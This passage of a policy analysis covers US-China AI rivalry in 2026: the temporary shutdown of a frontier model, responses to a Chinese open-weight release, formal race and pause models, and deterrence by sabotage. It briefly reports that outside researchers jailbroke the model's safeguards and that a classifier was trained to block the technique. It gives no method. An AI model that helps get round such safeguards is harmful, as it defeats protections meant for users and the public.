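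The order also hurt American research. It barred some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards, and Rozenshtein warned that lasting controls of this kind would make it hard for American developers to employ foreign talent. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to persuade Chinese-born researchers to go home. If they did, they could take with them some of the capability the order was meant to keep from China.

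### How access returned

On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned for customers worldwide on 1 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the shutdown lasted 18 days.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic announced nothing that would prevent foreigners from using Fable 5, so the government's main worry was probably the jailbreak all along.

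Lutnick's conditions required Anthropic to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he kept the right to restore the restrictions. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, and to provide computing power for government research. The dispute therefore ended with Anthropic making commitments to the government that the executive order had left voluntary.

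OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in late June only to a small group of approved customers, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not ideal. American developers could now expect to negotiate privately with Washington, without written rules, when the capability of their models jumped.

### Washington and the Chinese releases of July

American officials had much less control over Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July. They could not order Moonshot to switch it off, and once Moonshot published the weights, anyone could keep a copy.

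They had already considered several measures against Chinese models in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

- The Commerce Department thought about putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have required a licence for American dealings with them.
- Security agencies considered a public warning about Chinese developers, to discourage American companies from using their models.
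- The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, based on its powers to protect supply chains.

Officials who wanted to avoid stifling innovation stopped all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban. Sacks opposed it, writing that the leading closed developers wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. OpenAI and Anthropic would have gained from a ban, but that does not make the security concerns false.

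The administration settled on a narrower position within days. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defended open models and ordinary distillation while accusing Moonshot of copying Fable through large-scale covert distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". This position lets the government punish a Chinese company for how it made a model without forbidding Americans to use open models in general.

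Washington has practical and diplomatic reasons to stop short of a ban. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* notes that a ban on downloadable models would be nearly impossible to enforce. It would mostly bind law-abiding American companies, many of which use Chinese models to save money. The White House had earlier decided not to blacklist DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to TechRadar's *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*. One person familiar with the July discussions expected slower pressure instead, through government purchasing rules, threats of listing and public criticism of companies that use Chinese models.

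The administration's framework for testing frontier models before release, published in August, covered only developers that cooperate. Officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The limit on computing power rented abroad, the measure most likely to slow Moonshot, came only in November, four months after Kimi K3.

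### Beijing's measures

China's commerce ministry denied accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation is common in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this the first direct Chinese government response to the charges against Moonshot. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI development around the same time.

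While Chinese developers trail American ones, openness helps China by winning foreign users for its models and making American restrictions look selfish, especially just after Washington switched off Fable 5 worldwide. The mild export controls that Beijing proposed in October fit this policy, but Beijing may become less open if a Chinese developer takes the lead and has more to protect.

When Washington adds Chinese companies to a list, Beijing tends to respond in kind. On 22 June it barred Chinese exporters from supplying ten American companies with goods with both civilian and military uses, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Beijing said it was responding to an American list of companies with Chinese military ties. The ten included drone makers and two rare-earth producers but no AI developer. Although the dispute wasn't about a particular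 AI model, it suggests that China would retaliate if Moonshot were put on the Entity List, perhaps by restricting minerals or components that American industry needs.

### Speeding up

A government that fears falling behind can also give its own developers more money, chips and electricity, or remove rules that slow them down. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Governments that speed up are assuming that arriving first brings a large and lasting advantage. The main risk is that developers will cut back on safety to get there.

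Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled that risk in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

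Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a little less than *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore take the extra risk whenever

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which is the same as s > Δ / e

The leader knows this, so the safest level at which it can still win is

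s = Δ / e

In a simple model of the race, the chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's lead divided by the enmity between the rivals, and safety is complete if the lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the chance is 25%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises it to 50%, and so does halving the enmity to 0.4. When the rivals are almost level, the winner takes almost no care.

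The model predicts much more risk-taking if a breakthrough brings a newcomer level with the leader, but a newcomer that moves far ahead can be careful. The model is very simple, though. It has a single goal, only the first team to reach it gains anything, and neither team can learn from the other. It also assumes that both teams know exactly how dangerous their shortcuts are, whereas real developers probably underestimate the danger in some cases and overestimate it in others.

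In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing is itself the main source of danger, because a country that races may lose, start a war, or build AI that nobody can control. They think a race could cause a war because governments can't count AI capability as they count missiles, so both sides may expect to win. A country might also fear that a rival's AI will soon be able to find its nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles, and be tempted to act before that happens. James Fearon, a political scientist they cite, thinks countermeasures would defeat even very advanced AI that attempted this. Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear alone could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

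They also say that China does not yet appear determined to race to *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any human. The evidence in 2026 is mixed. China's main AI policy focuses on wide use of the technology, and its spending is a fraction of America's, but Chinese developers are plainly trying to match the best American models. A company can pursue a frontier model for commercial reasons without its government seeking military dominance, and outsiders would have trouble telling which motive is behind the effort.

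### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Anthropic wants the United States to extend its lead. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reports that Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, put the lead at six to nine months in July and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. That implies distillation shortened the lead by six to nine months, about twice the three or four months that other evidence makes likely.

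The safety argument for a longer lead is that a developer far ahead can stop to test a dangerous model without losing the lead. In the race model, a larger lead (Δ) allows a higher level of safety (*s*).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed ways to use such time in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for laws requiring frontier developers to assess risks, admit outside testers and have evaluators inside the company. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. A 90-day wait fits easily within a lead of six to nine months, but three in a row would add up to nine months.

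A slower leader would lose less of its lead than that sum suggests, according to Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a follower that advances partly by its own research and partly by learning from the leader. Learning is fast when the gap is wide and fades as it closes, because there is less left to learn. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after

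T = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month and *u* is the ratio of progress from learning to progress from the follower's own research. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from the leader. It then needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

The model strongly supports the view that a lead can be used to reduce risk. If both countries race at full speed, the chance of a catastrophe in Gan's example is 80%. It falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27% if both pause, so nearly all the benefit comes from the leader's pause. These probabilities are illustrative and based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project. They also rest on the generous assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both.

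However, some rules that slow only the leader can increase the total danger. Gan tests a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay, similar to Amodei's waiting period, before new models take part in AI research. Both reduce the danger from the leader's own models but raise the total danger when the follower keeps racing. They slow the leader most near the end of the process, when the follower can catch up at a very high level of capability. In Gan's model, one benefit of restricting what the follower can learn or compute is that slowing the follower avoids this problem.

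Gan's calculation assumes that the controls don't change the follower's intentions, and critics of the controls dispute that assumption. Rendall and colleagues think the United States should avoid provoking China into a race that China has not fully joined. Controls may increase both the lead Δ and the enmity *e* in the earlier formula, and they improve safety only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity. For example, a control that lengthens the lead by a third but raises enmity by half makes disaster more likely.

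Nobody has measured enmity, so the formula can't show which side is right. Recent events partly support each side. After four years of chip controls, Beijing agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI in September 2026, so the controls have not made talks impossible. But Beijing has spent those years building a domestic chip industry, which will make future controls less effective.

A lead also helps safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose. Anthropic, for example, decided in November to delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. The three leading American companies also compete with each other, and the gaps in capability between them are much smaller than the gap between the United States and China. A developer two months ahead of its nearest American rival cannot spend six months on testing just because China is six months behind.

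### Spying and sabotage

A government can try to steal a breakthrough. This helps only if the secret is small enough to copy and the thief has the chips to use it. Earlier thefts suggest that getting the documents may be easier than using them. Spying also risks escalation, because a country that finds an intruder in its computers can't easily tell whether the intruder came to copy a model or to damage it.

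Governments also spy to find out how far ahead a rival is, but theories differ on whether it is safer for them to know. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information generally makes a race more dangerous. In one case they model, two teams with complete enmity each have a capability that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capabilities, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, safety equals the lead, which averages one third, so the chance of disaster rises to about 67%. Teams that know a race is close also know how much safety they must give up to win. Deterrence and arms control, however, depend on each side knowing what the other is doing.

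Deterrence is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage any rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it, beginning with covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. They expect this threat to deter any country from making an open bid for dominance. They call the situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They think it already roughly describes relations between the great powers, and want governments to make it more stable by agreeing which acts would bring which response and by building data centres far from cities.

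Critics of Hendrycks and his colleagues doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an unmistakable attack, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND objected that this gives governments a reason to strike early, and that governments could not be confident a strike would stop a programme whose computing is spread over many sites. There is also no clear threshold for sabotage, since AI improves in steps and every new model is somewhat more dangerous than the last. Hendrycks and his colleagues can reply that governments will be tempted to sabotage each other with or without agreed rules, so it is better to have them.

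The objection most relevant to newcomers comes from Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which argues that a country could easily miss a rival's progress or imagine progress that isn't there, and cites the surprise over DeepSeek's R1. A satellite can find a giant data centre, but not a better training method at a start-up that rents its chips. Deterrence by sabotage should therefore work best against the largest and best-known developers, and worst against a newcomer with a breakthrough.

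### Negotiating a pause

If neither country can safely stop alone for long, they might agree to stop together. The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement in which the United States and China would pause AI development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. Each would declare its chips, and inspectors would audit data centres. Gan examines how long such an agreement could last if each country expects the other to cheat whenever it would benefit from doing so.

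In the model, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the longer a country waits before secretly resuming research, the more compute it has. The gap in capability stays the same, but the time needed to close it shrinks. A country that discovers cheating must respond within that time or lose its lead.

More monitoring makes it likelier that inspectors will catch a cheat in time, but it costs money. Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1 for an open race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because

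0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

Inspectors need a higher rate of discovery to reach 32% when there is less time to respond. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from avoiding the race, and in the example that limit allows enough monitoring for 5.6 discoveries per 100 months of cheating.

| Months into the pause | Time a secret cheat needs to catch up | Discoveries needed per 100 months | Within the limit of 5.6? |
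|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 3.2 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4 | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.9 months | 5.6 | Only just |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7 | No |

The agreement therefore stops being worthwhile after almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost means the agreement is never worthwhile. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can check that the other is doing it, the pause lasts 25.5 months. These periods are all well short of the five years that the AI Futures Project proposes, so a pause that long would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips.

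The exact months mean little because the model's values are assumptions. Gan says no evidence guides the two that matter most, what a country gains from surviving and what it gains from control. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, even though in the main example the original leader would still reach the final level of capability first. An agreement that only just deters cheating leaves a 68% chance that a country that cheats anyway will succeed. The numbers are less robust than the general point that inspectors who are quick enough in the first year may be too slow in the third.

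A breakthrough would make the problem worse. In one variation, a follower six months behind has as much compute as the leader and catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. The agreement needs at least 6.9 months, so at the same monitoring cost the two countries could not begin a pause. A method that multiplied the follower's effective compute would have a similar effect, and inspectors who count chips would not notice it. A newcomer in a third country would not be a party to the agreement.

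### Where the newcomer is

If the newcomer is American, Washington can act fastest. It can demand early access, limit who uses the model or switch it off, as it did with Fable 5. The risk is that it will act clumsily. Anthropic had technical staff to send to the Commerce Department, years of joint testing behind it and plenty of other products to sell, yet restoring access still took 18 days. A start-up with one model and no contacts in government might lose its customers or investors in that time. Beijing's realistic options would be to copy the method, recruit the people or steal the model.

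If the newcomer is Chinese, Washington can make threats quickly, but its strongest tools work slowly. Sanctions and limits on chips can hold back the next model but can't recall the current one. Beijing would have to choose, as Washington did in June, between letting a national champion sell to the world and keeping a strategic advantage at home. So far Beijing has mostly let its developers publish, but none of them has yet been ahead, so this is weak evidence of what it would do if one were.

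A newcomer in a third country, such as France or Japan, would have a better chance of support at home because of the June directive. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the directive confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about depending on American technology. European politicians called it a "kill switch". Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks they misread the order, which probably reflected a real security concern and was not aimed at allies. He is probably right about the motive, but a European hospital or bank that builds on Claude has to plan for losing access whatever the reason. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the restrictions have already helped AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia.

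Neither the United States nor China could give orders to a newcomer based in another country, but both could pressure it. Washington could delay its chips, since many countries need American licences to buy them, or offer it investment and a market. An allied government would probably resist a demand to hand over the model, but it might accept joint testing of the kind Britain and the United States already do.

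The hardest case is a newcomer whose security and safety practices nobody has tested. Anthropic, the US and British governments and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but Amazon's researchers still found a way around them within days. A company that had done little testing would probably have much worse flaws and not know it. Weak security matters as much, because limiting who may buy access achieves very little if an intelligence service can steal the weights.

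Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring every developer to meet the same rules for access to the American market, based on tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. A companion Just Security article, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also starts with testing but emphasizes restrictions more. Applying the same tests to every developer would be easier to defend abroad than banning Chinese models, and a newcomer would know what standard it had to meet. The tests would work best for models that developers keep on their own servers.

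Governments have to test an open-weight model before its developer publishes the weights. According to Lawfare, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. The American and British institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July, so they can work that quickly when a developer leaves a gap between announcement and release. They had no power to delay the release, however, and they would have no time to test a newcomer's model first if its weights were published on the day it was announced.
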